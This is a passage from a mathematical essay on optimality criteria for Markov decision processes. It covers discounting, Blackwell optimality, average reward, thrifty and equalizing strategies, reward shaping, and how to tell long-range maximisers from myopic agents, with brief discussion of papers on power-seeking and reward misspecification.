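The agent should enter the red room first if T is odd and the blue room first if T is even. The best first move therefore keeps alternating as T grows, although the value of the junction is 1 for every T. We could require only that a policy be optimal for infinitely many T, but both moves meet that criterion, so it doesn't determine which to choose.

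### Letting the end come at random

Discounting replaces the fixed end with a random one. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ at each time t = 0, 1, 2, …, provided it has not already stopped, then it stops at time t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. The discounted sum of utilities, multiplied by 1 − γ, is therefore the expected utility of the state in which the process stops. With γ = 0.99, the process stops after 99 steps on average.

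When the process ends at a random time, the best choice at the junction doesn't depend on having an odd or even final step. Counting from the first room, red first is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and blue first is worth γ/(1 − γ²), so red first is worth 1/(1 + γ) more for every γ.

The weakness is that any fixed γ is too short-sighted for some processes. Suppose the agent can have 1 now or 2 after k steps. Waiting is better only if 2γᵏ > 1, which means

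γ > 2^(−1/k).

| Delay k | γ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.9931 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 |

The same thresholds apply if the agent chooses between a state worth 1 per step from now on and a state worth 2 per step from step k on, with no reward before then. An agent with γ = 0.99 will wait 68 steps to double its reward per step, but not 69. For every γ below 1, a long enough delay makes the agent choose the smaller reward, so no single discount factor makes an agent far-sighted in every environment.

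### Blackwell optimality

The statistician David Blackwell found a way around this in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ̄ < 1 such that the policy is optimal for every discount factor γ with γ̄ ≤ γ < 1. The threshold γ̄ depends on the process, so the definition doesn't fix a value of γ.

Blackwell proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the argument. The values of a stationary policy solve the linear equations v = r + γPv, where P is the policy's matrix of transition probabilities. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in any state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. Because there are finitely many deterministic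 stationary policies, their order can change at only finitely many discount factors, the largest of which is below 1. Above that discount factor the order is fixed, so a policy that is optimal for one such γ is optimal for all of them.

Below that point the order can change more than once. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions, each followed by a short series of rewards and then none.

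| Action | Rewards at steps 0, 1 and 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

The first action is best when γ is below 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the second is best, because the agent gives weight to the 6 but too little to the −8 that follows. From 1/2 on, the first is best again, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal action. But the third action ties with it at exactly 3/4, so an agent that solved the problem with γ = 3/4 might choose the third. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Here it is 3/4, not 1/2, and they add that earlier writers had often confused the two numbers. With longer series of rewards, the best action can switch any number of times before it settles.

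Does a Blackwell-optimal policy ignore the near future, as a policy for a final-state utility does? It doesn't. For γ close to 1, a stationary policy's value has the form

V = g/(1 − γ) + h₀ + h₁(1 − γ) + …

where g is its average reward per step and h₀ is, roughly, what it gains or loses in total before settling down to that average. As γ approaches 1 the first term outweighs all the others, so a difference in g decides the matter. If two policies have the same g, then h₀ decides, then h₁, and so on. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, describe this as a ladder of criteria, which the operations researcher Arthur Veinott introduced. On the lowest rung the agent compares only averages. With n states, it never needs to go beyond the coefficient h of index n − 2 to reach Blackwell optimality.

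Two options can tie on both the average reward and h₀. Suppose one option pays nothing, and another pays 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on. Both have an average of 0. The second is worth (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1, so h₀ is also 0 for both. The second option wins on the next coefficient, which is 1/2 for it and 0 for the first. At the junction with the red and blue rooms, the averages tie at 1/2, and red wins on h₀ because of its head start. Blackwell optimality thus compares long-run averages first and uses nearer-term rewards to break ties.

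### How close to 1 is close enough?

Anyone who knows an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving one ordinary discounted problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain a bound by treating each crossing point as the root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that also has a root at 1. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't lie arbitrarily close together. For a process with n states, this places the Blackwell discount factor below 1 − η, with

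η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N), N = 2n − 1, L = 2n · r · m²ⁿ · 4ⁿ,

where m is a common denominator for all the probabilities and rewards, and r is the largest numerator of a reward.

Later work has moved the bound a long way from 1. Gaubert and colleagues use the fact that only the distance from 1 matters, not the distance between any two roots. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, then show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state. This gives smaller polynomials, of degree at most n − 1. They state their bound for the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which at the Blackwell discount factor is at least

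1 / (4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)).

W is the largest absolute value of a whole-number reward, M is the common denominator of the probabilities, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Both papers study two-player games, and an MDP is the special case with one player.

For a deterministic process in which every reward is −1, 0 or 1, the three formulas give these upper bounds on the Blackwell discount factor:

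| Source of the bound | 2 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 − 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 0.993 | 0.9999998 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.923 | 0.9995 |

These are guarantees for the worst case. In the two-state process with a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, any γ above 0 is enough.

Some processes do need an extreme γ, as an example from Allamigeon and colleagues makes clear. In one version with ten states, an agent can do nothing forever, at no cost, or it can try to throw nine heads in a row. It pays 1 for the first toss of each attempt, and a tail sends it back to the start. After the ninth head it receives 1 per step forever. Trying is Blackwell optimal, since the agent succeeds sooner or later and the income never stops. But an agent with a fixed discount factor tries only if

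γ⁹ / (1 − γ) > 2⁹,

which requires a γ above 0.998. If each stage succeeds one time in ten instead of one time in two, γ must be within about a billionth of 1. For a process of this size with coin tosses, the general bound allows a gap of about a millionth, against the 0.002 that the example needs. Allamigeon and colleagues describe closing the remaining distance between the bound and the worst known example as an important open problem.

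The number of states alone does not limit how close to 1 γ must be. An agent choosing between 1 now and 1.001 at the next step will wait only if γ exceeds 0.999, and this threshold approaches 1 as the difference between the payoffs shrinks. Every formula therefore also includes the size of the rewards.

### Average reward and unlimited waste

The average reward per step is the lowest criterion in the hierarchy and the closest to the idea that only the distant future counts. At the junction, both first moves give an average of 1/2, so the agent may enter either room. Averaging over time removes the dependence on whether T is odd or even.

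A stronger version of the idea requires one strategy to do well over every long period at once. For two-player games, *Acyclic Gambling Games* (2017) calls w the uniform value if, for any ε > 0, a player has a strategy whose average payoff over the first n steps is at least w − ε for all sufficiently large n, and the opponent can hold the player to w in the same sense. If a uniform value exists, it equals both the limit of the n-step values and the limit of the discounted values. So as the horizon grows, the average payoff the agent can get approaches the same limit whether the horizon is fixed or random, even where the best first move differs.

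The drawback is that the utility an agent receives in any finite period does not affect its long-run average. In the two-state process with u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0, an agent may spend its first million steps in B and still achieve the best possible average. It can even keep returning to B forever. If it spends steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on in B, and all other steps in A, it is in B for only six of the first million steps. Its average tends to 1, although its total loss grows without limit.

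A final-state utility doesn't penalise delay either, but its last step acts as a deadline, and an agent that isn't in A by then has failed. With an average reward, there is no deadline. "Wait in B for n steps, then go to A" is optimal for every n, while "wait in B forever" is as bad as possible. A small change to a stationary policy can also make the difference between the best and worst average. An agent that leaves B with probability one in a million at each step, and then stays in A, has an average reward of 1. If that probability is zero, its average reward from B is 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention this kind of jump as one reason why average reward is awkward for methods that improve a policy by small steps.

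Because only the long run counts, whether a first action is average-optimal depends on where it lets the agent end up. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) describes each policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Suppose that, after the states are relabelled, every such pattern available after one action is also available after a second, which may allow other patterns too. The paper proves that the second action is then average-optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if we take any reward function and reassign its values to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the second action as favour the first.

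For example, suppose a left-hand door leads to one room, a right-hand door leads to a choice of two, and the agent stays forever in the room it picks. In four of the six ways to give the three rooms rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the best room is on the right. A corollary is that average-optimal policies tend not to settle in any given state if the agent could settle in another.

The theorem counts reward functions, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular policy has a distant goal. The count also depends on the modelling choices that Turner's critics objected to. For example, if we describe the left-hand room as three separate end states, most reward functions make the left-hand door the better choice.

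### A prize the agent can always collect later

An agent that can always put off going to A faces the simplest case of a problem that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Their gambler has a current fortune and a set of available bets, each of which is a probability distribution over the next fortune. Fortunes have utilities, but the gambler receives nothing along the way, so this is an MDP with no near reward. If play never stops, we can measure a strategy by the expected lim sup of u(s_t), the last criterion in the opening table.

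Let V(s) be the most that any strategy can achieve from s. Then for every strategy and every time t,

V(s₀) ≥ E[V(s₁)] ≥ … ≥ E[V(s_t)] ≥ E[lim sup u].

The inequalities between the values hold because V(s) already allows for the best possible next move, so no move can raise the expected value. The last one holds because no strategy can achieve more from s_t onwards than V(s_t). The strategy is optimal exactly when its result, on the far right, equals V(s₀), and this requires two things:

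- E[V(s_t)] must never fall below V(s₀). A strategy with this property is thrifty.
- The limit of E[V(s_t)] must equal the expected lim sup of the utility. A strategy with this property is equalizing.

A thrifty strategy never wastes value, and an equalizing one eventually turns its value into utility. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, restated Dubins and Savage's result in standard probability theory instead of the more general kind they had used, and added conditions for a strategy to be within ε of the best. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) applies the idea of thrift beyond gambling, to problems in continuous time. There, the value under a thrifty strategy is a martingale, a process whose expected future level always equals its present level.

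A thrifty agent always picks an action with the highest expected next value, so thrift is equivalent to the Bellman equation with zero reward. In a process that ends at T, a thrifty strategy is optimal. The condition V(s, T) = u(s) makes every strategy equalizing, because value equals utility at the last step whatever the agent does. Without a last step, the equalizing condition must be required separately.

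Suppose an agent can collect a fixed prize of 1 at any time. Its position is worth 1 before and after each step of waiting, because it can still collect, so waiting is thrifty. An agent that waits forever never makes a move that loses value, but it ends up with nothing. The same is true of *Always stay* from state B. Both A and B have value 1 when u(A) = 1, so every policy in the two-state process is thrifty, and only the equalizing condition separates good policies from bad ones.

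Now let the prize grow, so that an agent that collects it after n steps gets 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Waiting is worth 1 at every step, since the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. A strategy that collects loses a little value, so it isn't thrifty, and one that never collects isn't equalizing. No strategy is therefore optimal, but for any ε > 0 there is a strategy whose value is within ε of 1.

Discounting gives this agent a definite time to collect, the n that maximises γⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ). But the answer moves as γ changes.

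| γ | Best time to collect |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | step 3 |
| 0.99 | step 6 |
| 0.999 | step 9 |

As γ approaches 1, the best time to take the prize grows without limit, so no policy is optimal for all γ close to 1 and no Blackwell-optimal policy exists. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes finitely many states, and this process has infinitely many, one for each size of the prize.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox (2013) has the same structure. An agent wants somebody to press a button, no matter when. Before each step, it considers whether it can safely leave the job to its successor, the agent that will act next. The successor has the same goal and reasons the same way, so the agent concludes that the successor will either press the button or make sure that someone does. The agent therefore waits, as does every later one, and nobody ever presses the button. Each agent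 is right that waiting loses nothing if its successor can be relied on, which is the thrifty condition, but nothing in the chain ensures that the equalizing condition holds. The paradox adds a logical difficulty, because the agents rely on proofs about each other instead of a table of values. In both cases, a deadline or even a slight preference for pressing the button sooner would prevent the endless waiting.

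*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that, for a different reason, fails to collect a large reward. The process has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent can reach the goal only through the middle state, and after each visit to the goal it has to spend a long time in the common state. To maximise its average reward, it should keep repeating this cycle. Although the middle state's reward is negative, its value is high because the goal is one step away.

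Suppose a designer estimates the rewards from people's choices and gives the middle state M/20 instead of −1, because people chose it for what it leads to. If the wait in the common state is long enough, the agent maximises its estimated reward by staying in the middle state, where it earns M/20 per step. Its true reward there is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect when M is large and the goal is hard to revisit. This agent fails because the designer rewarded the middle state for its own sake, whereas the agent with the fixed prize has the right goal but never acts on it.

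The lim sup, in turn, is too easy to satisfy. *Always move* is in A at every second step, so with u(A) = 1 its lim sup is 1 from both states, and it counts as a maximiser of a non-trivial utility. An agent that visits A only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also has a lim sup of 1, although the share of its time in A tends to zero. The lim inf, which is the lowest utility that occurs infinitely often when there are finitely many utility values, is 0 for both agents. It therefore agrees with the theorem on final states, under which *Always move* fails.

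Agents that maximise the expected lim sup don't need elaborate memories. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) proves that if an optimal strategy exists in a process with countably infinitely many states, then some randomised strategy that looks only at the current state is optimal, and so is some deterministic strategy that looks only at the current state and the time. This answers a question that Sudderth had posed.

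### Which preferences lead to which criterion?

So far we have chosen a criterion and looked at its results. Decision theorists work in the other direction, and ask which criteria follow from plausible conditions on preferences. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts with an agent's preferences over pairs of a state and a policy to follow from there. Four of his seven axioms are the standard ones for expected utility. The other three concern planning:

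- actions that the agent will never be in a position to take make no difference;
- the agent ranks plans for later in the same way before and after its next action;
- if the agent follows a policy π for n steps and then some other policy, the utility of this plan approaches the utility of π as n grows.

Pitis calls the last one horizon continuity. From the seven axioms he derives a utility of the form

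U(s, a, π) = r(s, a) + γ(s, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′, π),

where U(s, a, π) is the utility of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The discount factor depends on the state and the action. It may even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. The axioms don't imply a fixed γ. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff, and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back. He gives utilities to the three paths and to four routes that change level. There seems to be nothing irrational about these numbers, but no fixed γ with three states reproduces them. Fitting rewards to the optimal routes puts the high and middle paths in the wrong order.

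Horizon continuity excludes the average criterion almost completely. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other. If it follows any policy π, however bad, for n steps and then switches to an average-optimal policy, it still achieves the best possible average. This is true for every n, so by horizon continuity π itself must achieve the best possible average. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the utility is trivial. The same argument works for any criterion that ignores finite beginnings, including the lim sup and the lim inf. The axiom prevents an agent from being indifferent to each delay yet opposed to endless delay, but only by ruling out agents that care solely about the distant future.

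Blackwell optimality conflicts with a different axiom, the standard axiom of continuity. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, this axiom requires some gamble between X and Z that the agent finds exactly as good as Y. Let X be an income of 1 per step forever, Y a single payment of 1, and Z nothing. A gamble with any chance of X, however small, has a positive average reward per step, so it beats Y when γ is close enough to 1. A gamble with no chance of X is Z, which is worse than Y, so no gamble is exactly as good as Y.

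In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues avoid both conflicts by applying their axioms only to histories of finite length. To the standard axioms they add temporal γ-indifference, which governs what happens when the same transition t comes before each of two histories. The strength of the preference between them must change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a utility with

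u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t · h is the history h with t placed in front. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives discounted reward. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories comes with the extra transition, and the utility is total reward, which also covers the average case.

The definition deals with endless processes only in how the agent compares policies. The agent weakly prefers one policy to another if, for all sufficiently large n, the first does at least as well over the first n steps. Suppose γ(t) = 1, each visit to the red room gives a reward of 1, and two policies alternate between the red room and another room. The policy that starts with the red room is ahead after an odd number of steps and level after an even number, so the agent prefers it. This comparison can distinguish policies with the same average reward because it also counts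 a finite head start.

A utility on the latest state fits the same scheme if each observation records both the previous state and the present one. We set the reward for each step to u(present state) − u(previous state), with γ(t) = 1. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total after n steps is u(s_n) − u(s₀), which ranks policies by the state at a distant time n. At the junction, the red-first policy has the higher total when n is odd, and the blue-first policy when n is even. Neither policy's total stays at least as high as the other's from some point on, so the agent neither prefers one policy nor is indifferent between them.

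## What separates a long-range maximiser from a short-horizon one?

In a fixed process, a myopic agent with a suitable reward would make the same choices as a long-range maximiser, so those choices never rule out a short horizon. Many myopic agents, however, behave in ways that no distant goal explains. An observer can tell the two apart only by knowing where the near rewards are, or by changing a distant part of the process and checking whether the agent's present behaviour changes.

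### Carrying a distant utility back to the present

Suppose an agent cares only about some distant outcome X, with utility u(X). Each action A available now has an expected utility

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

where do(A) means that we set the action to A and let everything else follow. An agent that picks the action with the highest u′ looks only one step ahead, yet it chooses what the long-range agent would. In an MDP with a last time step T, this one-step reward is the expected value of the next state:

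r(t, s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t+1)

In the number game, a player who holds 23 with two turns left would get a reward of 70 for moving to 23, 76 for moving to 25, 24 for moving to 22, or 72 for moving to 70. A player who wants only this reward moves to 25, which is also the right move for finishing on a high number.

Wentworth considered this objection to his idea of optimisation at a distance, and answered that the equivalence holds in only one direction. For example, *always stay* is optimal for a myopic agent that gets a reward of 1 for staying, but not for any non-trivial utility over final states. Adam Shimi, who had suggested to Wentworth that distance might matter, thought it did because there seem to be more ways to optimise something nearby than to optimise one particular thing far away. In the two-state process with three steps, all 64 time-dependent policies are optimal for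 some one-step reward, but only 32 are optimal for a non-trivial final-state utility.

The carried-back reward combines the agent's goal and the later transition probabilities in a single number, so a myopic agent can match a long-range one in one process and then choose the wrong actions when the later transitions change.

### Paying for progress

An agent with a longer horizon may behave badly if its reward at each step is the value of the next state. It adds these payments up, and a route through many valuable states can have a high total without ever reaching the goal. It is safer to pay for changes in value. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result of this kind. Let Φ be a potential, which is any function that gives each state a number, and add to the existing near reward a bonus of

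F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Designers use such bonuses to guide a learning program towards a reward that it would rarely find by chance, a practice called reward shaping. If we discount the bonuses and add them up over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

Σ γᵗ F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless process with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent can't affect it, so the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, states the converse, that if a bonus doesn't have this form, there are transition rules and a near reward for which no policy optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

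Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. For example, a designer who wants an agent to go to A in the two-state process might give it a bonus of 1 for each move from B to A and nothing for the move back. Over ten steps from B, an agent that goes to A and stays there gets 1, while one that moves back and forth gets 5. If the bonus instead comes from a potential of 1 in A and 0 in B, with no discounting, the agent loses 1 each time it returns to B, so a round trip adds nothing to its total.

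When the process has a last step, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on where the agent finishes. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that learning programs always work with a finite horizon in practice, so maximising the shaped reward is not the same as maximising the original one. The usual remedy, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to set the potential to zero at every terminal state, with a similar condition at a fixed horizon.

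The leftover term that designers want to remove is a final-state utility. If there is no other reward and γ = 1, the bonuses add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is also non-trivial, an agent that maximises this sum is a long-range maximiser with u = Φ, even though it may receive a reward at every step.

We can recognise such a reward by checking whether its discounted sum is the same along any two paths of equal length between the same two states. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) studies rewards with this property. The reward for staying lacks it, because an agent that starts at A and ends at A two steps later earns 2 by staying twice but 0 by leaving and returning. If paths never merge, there are no two such paths to compare, so every reward has the property.

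Suppose the potential is the value function of a final-state utility, again with γ = 1. The bonus is then V(s′, t+1) − V(s, t). Its expected value is never above zero, and it equals zero only for a best action. An agent therefore has the same best actions whether it looks one step ahead, five steps ahead or all the way to the end, so an observer of this process could not infer the agent's horizon from its behaviour.

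### Mistaking value for reward

A three-state example from Marklund and colleagues illustrates the difference between rewarding an agent for value and rewarding it for changes in value. The states are a common state, a middle state with reward −1, and a goal with reward M that the agent can reach only through the middle state. In one of their illustrations, M = 20 and an agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with probability 1/15 at each step. A full cycle then takes 17 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step.

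| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

Suppose an agent's reward is the value of the state it enters. If it looks only one step ahead, it behaves well and moves from the middle state to the goal, because entering the goal earns 18.9 and staying earns 16.8. If it maximises its long-run average reward, it stays in the middle state and earns 16.8 per step. The cycle would earn only about 2.1 per step, because the agent would spend most of its time waiting in the common state.

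If the reward is instead the true reward plus the change in value, every step of the right cycle has an expected reward of 1.12, and staying in the middle state gives −1. Agents then behave well whatever their horizon.

A reward can also mix the two. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

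They show how a designer could end up with β = 1 by accident. Suppose people compare pairs of single transitions from the same state and tend to choose the one that leads to the higher-value state. A common reward-learning method assumes that people choose by reward alone. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, this method returns the value function plus a constant. In the example above, an agent that maximises the learned reward would stay in the middle state for any M greater than about 1.08.

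Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three-state process. They expect a similar problem wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in states with high value but low reward.

### A stretch with no reward

Suppose we know the near reward, perhaps from the rules of a task. A k-step maximiser chooses its action to maximise the total of the next k rewards and ignores later ones. If it can't earn or lose anything within k steps, all its options are equally good. A long-range maximiser in the same position may have only one good option.

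A player of the number game holds 23 with four turns left and wants to finish on a high number. When options tie, the player leaves the number unchanged.

| Turns the player looks ahead | Final number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 76 |
| 3 | 82 |
| 4 | 88 |

Only a player who looks all four turns ahead has a reason to begin by moving to 25. (The best route continues through 27 and 29 to 88.)

Discounting doesn't have this effect. An agent with γ = 0.5 plays the number game perfectly, because discounting reduces the utility of every final number by the same factor. Discounting makes an agent short-sighted only when the agent could get some utility sooner instead.

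An agent might also make the right choices by luck, but if it tosses a coin between two tied options, it has only about one chance in a thousand of making ten right choices in a row. A fixed habit is harder to rule out. A player who looks only one turn ahead, but adds 2 whenever the options tie, goes from 23 to 25, 27 and 29, and then triples to reach 88, just as a player who had planned the whole route from 23 would.

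### Changing the distant part of the process

One way to tell a long-range maximiser from a short-horizon one is to compare their choices in two processes that have the same transitions and rewards for the next k steps but differ after that. The same actions are best for a k-step maximiser in both processes, because its options have the same totals. A long-range maximiser may have a reason to choose differently in the two processes.

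For example, suppose the player holds 23 with two turns left in the number game, and the operation that halves even numbers and triples odd ones is available on this turn but not on the last. The other three operations are available on both turns. One of them doubles a number divisible by 5, so the player can still turn 25 into 50 on the last turn.

| Number after this turn | Best final number, usual rules | Best final number, changed rules |
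|---|---|---|
| 23 | 70 | 25 |
| 25 | 76 | 50 |
| 22 | 24 | 24 |
| 70 | 72 | 72 |

A player who wants a high final number moves to 25 under the usual rules and to 70 under the changed ones. A myopic player whose rewards are the values in the middle column moves to 25 in both cases. Under the changed rules, the best this player can then do is double 25 and finish on 50.

This test works only if the reward stays fixed. If somebody recalculates the reward for the new rules, the myopic player will switch too, but then the person setting the reward has looked ahead, not the player.

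A policy specifies what to do in only one process, so the test also requires knowing which policy the agent would follow in each of several processes with the same final states. The agent counts as a long-range maximiser across all of them if a single non-trivial utility makes all those policies optimal. When transitions are deterministic, we can draw the arrows from all the processes in one revealed-preference graph and apply the same condition as before. Each new process can add arrows, so an agent that passes in every process separately may still fail overall. A printed table of good moves is likely to fail the test once the later rules change.

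An agent that doesn't switch isn't necessarily short-sighted. Its old action may still be the best one, or it may not know about the change. The party planner will still drive to the baker's if nobody has told her it has shut.

### What skill at long tasks reveals

To adjust to a change in the later rules, an agent needs information about them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is good at long tasks. They consider a finite process in which the agent sees the state and can reach any state from any other. The agent doesn't randomise, and it can pursue whatever goal the observer gives it.

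A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach s eventually" or "be in s′ at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The observer can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

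√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The observer works out the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Each goal involves trying this action 25 times. The agent can begin with action a and succeed if the transition to s′ happens at most k times, or begin with another action, b, and succeed if it happens more than k times. A perfect agent begins with the action that gives it the better chance of success.

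The observer raises k from 0 until the agent's first action changes from b to a, which happens when k reaches the median number of transitions. For P = 0.5 and 25 tries, the median is 12 or 13, so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52. The error of 0.02 is well within the limit of 0.10. Each try takes two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so 25 tries give a depth of 51.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this method on random processes with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and tested them on goals of different depths. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Because these agents planned with a learned model, the experiment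 shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but it can't show that agents built without a model also have one.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent's choices place no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve at the next step. This is because all the actions might have the same effects. Every action would then be equally good for every immediate goal, and the agent's choices would be consistent with any probability between 0 and 1. The choices do still rank the actions. If the agent picks a over b when the goal is to be in s′ at the next step, then a is at least as likely as b to lead there.

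This separates agents that are competent only at the next step from agents that are competent at long sequences. But it concerns agents that can pursue many goals, whereas a long-range maximiser may have only one. An observer can learn little about the rest of a larger process from *Head for A*. Depth also differs from distance in time. "Reach s eventually" has a depth of 1 however long the journey takes, and the theorem gives no useful limit at that depth. Richens and colleagues add that although the policy contains the information needed for a model, the agent doesn't necessarily use one to plan.

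Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Handling new goals takes strictly less knowledge. If two variables in the state affect each other within a single time step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one is the cause, but it may need to know which is the cause if somebody changes one of them from outside.

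*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that can't see the state. The failure rate must be below one half, or an agent could toss a coin for each either-or goal and reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also weaker, at about 0.18 instead of 0.10 for P = 0.5, 25 tries and δ = 0. For agents that don't randomise and can see the state, Cifuentes needs far fewer goals than Richens and colleagues, because a choice between two sequences is enough each time.

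The extension to hidden states shows less than it seems to. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it. Because none of the goals has a deadline, the agent needs to know the relevant probability only to choose its first action, and can then do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes acknowledges this and adds that the result might fail if delay were penalised. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world.

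### When the end has no effect on the beginning

An agent with a goal for the last step can still behave, for most of the process, as if it had none. Economists call a similar pattern a "turnpike", after the American term for a toll road. On a long journey, a driver saves time by joining the fast road, staying on it for most of the way and leaving it near the destination. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) describes the classical theorem this way: the best path between two given points moves close to the best steady level, stays there for most of the time and heads for the end point only in the final periods.

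Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, studied MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. He proved that if the planning horizon is long enough, the best first decision is also optimal for an infinite horizon. He also gave an upper bound on how long the horizon has to be.

Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a proof that allows a utility on the final state as well as rewards at each step. Let W_k be the best discounted total with k steps left, including the final utility, and let W_∞ be the best total in the endless process. Each extra step multiplies the largest difference between W_k and W_∞ by at most γ, so the difference shrinks towards zero whatever the final utility is. Let Δ be the smallest loss from any wrong action in the endless process. Once the difference is below Δ/2 for k steps, no such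 action can be best with k + 1 steps left. Piunovskiy calls the smallest k from which this always holds the turnpike integer, K*. If the endless process has only one best action in each state, the final utility affects the agent's choices only during the last K* steps.

Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and can't leave the one it picks. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives a single reward at the last step.

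| Prize | Longest process in which the agent picks the prize, γ = 0.9 | The same with no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 steps | 999 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 109 steps | 999,999 steps |

With discounting, making the prize a thousand times larger changes the agent's choice only in processes of 44 to 109 steps. In longer processes, it picks the room with the steady reward, just as it would if there were no prize.

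When there are no near rewards, the final utility can guide the agent from the first step, however long the process is. The turnpike theorem still holds, but it rules out no actions, because every action is optimal in an endless process without rewards. Piunovskiy treats this case separately and sets Δ to infinity. Even a tiny near reward can change the agent's choice. With a prize of 1,000 and γ = 0.9, the agent prefers a steady reward of 0.001 per step to the prize in any process longer than 109 steps.

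Without discounting, the theorem needs a further condition. Piunovskiy shows that if, as the horizon grows, an extra step adds nearly the same amount to the best total reward in every state, then all but the last few decisions must be optimal for the average reward. This condition can fail when the process is periodic.

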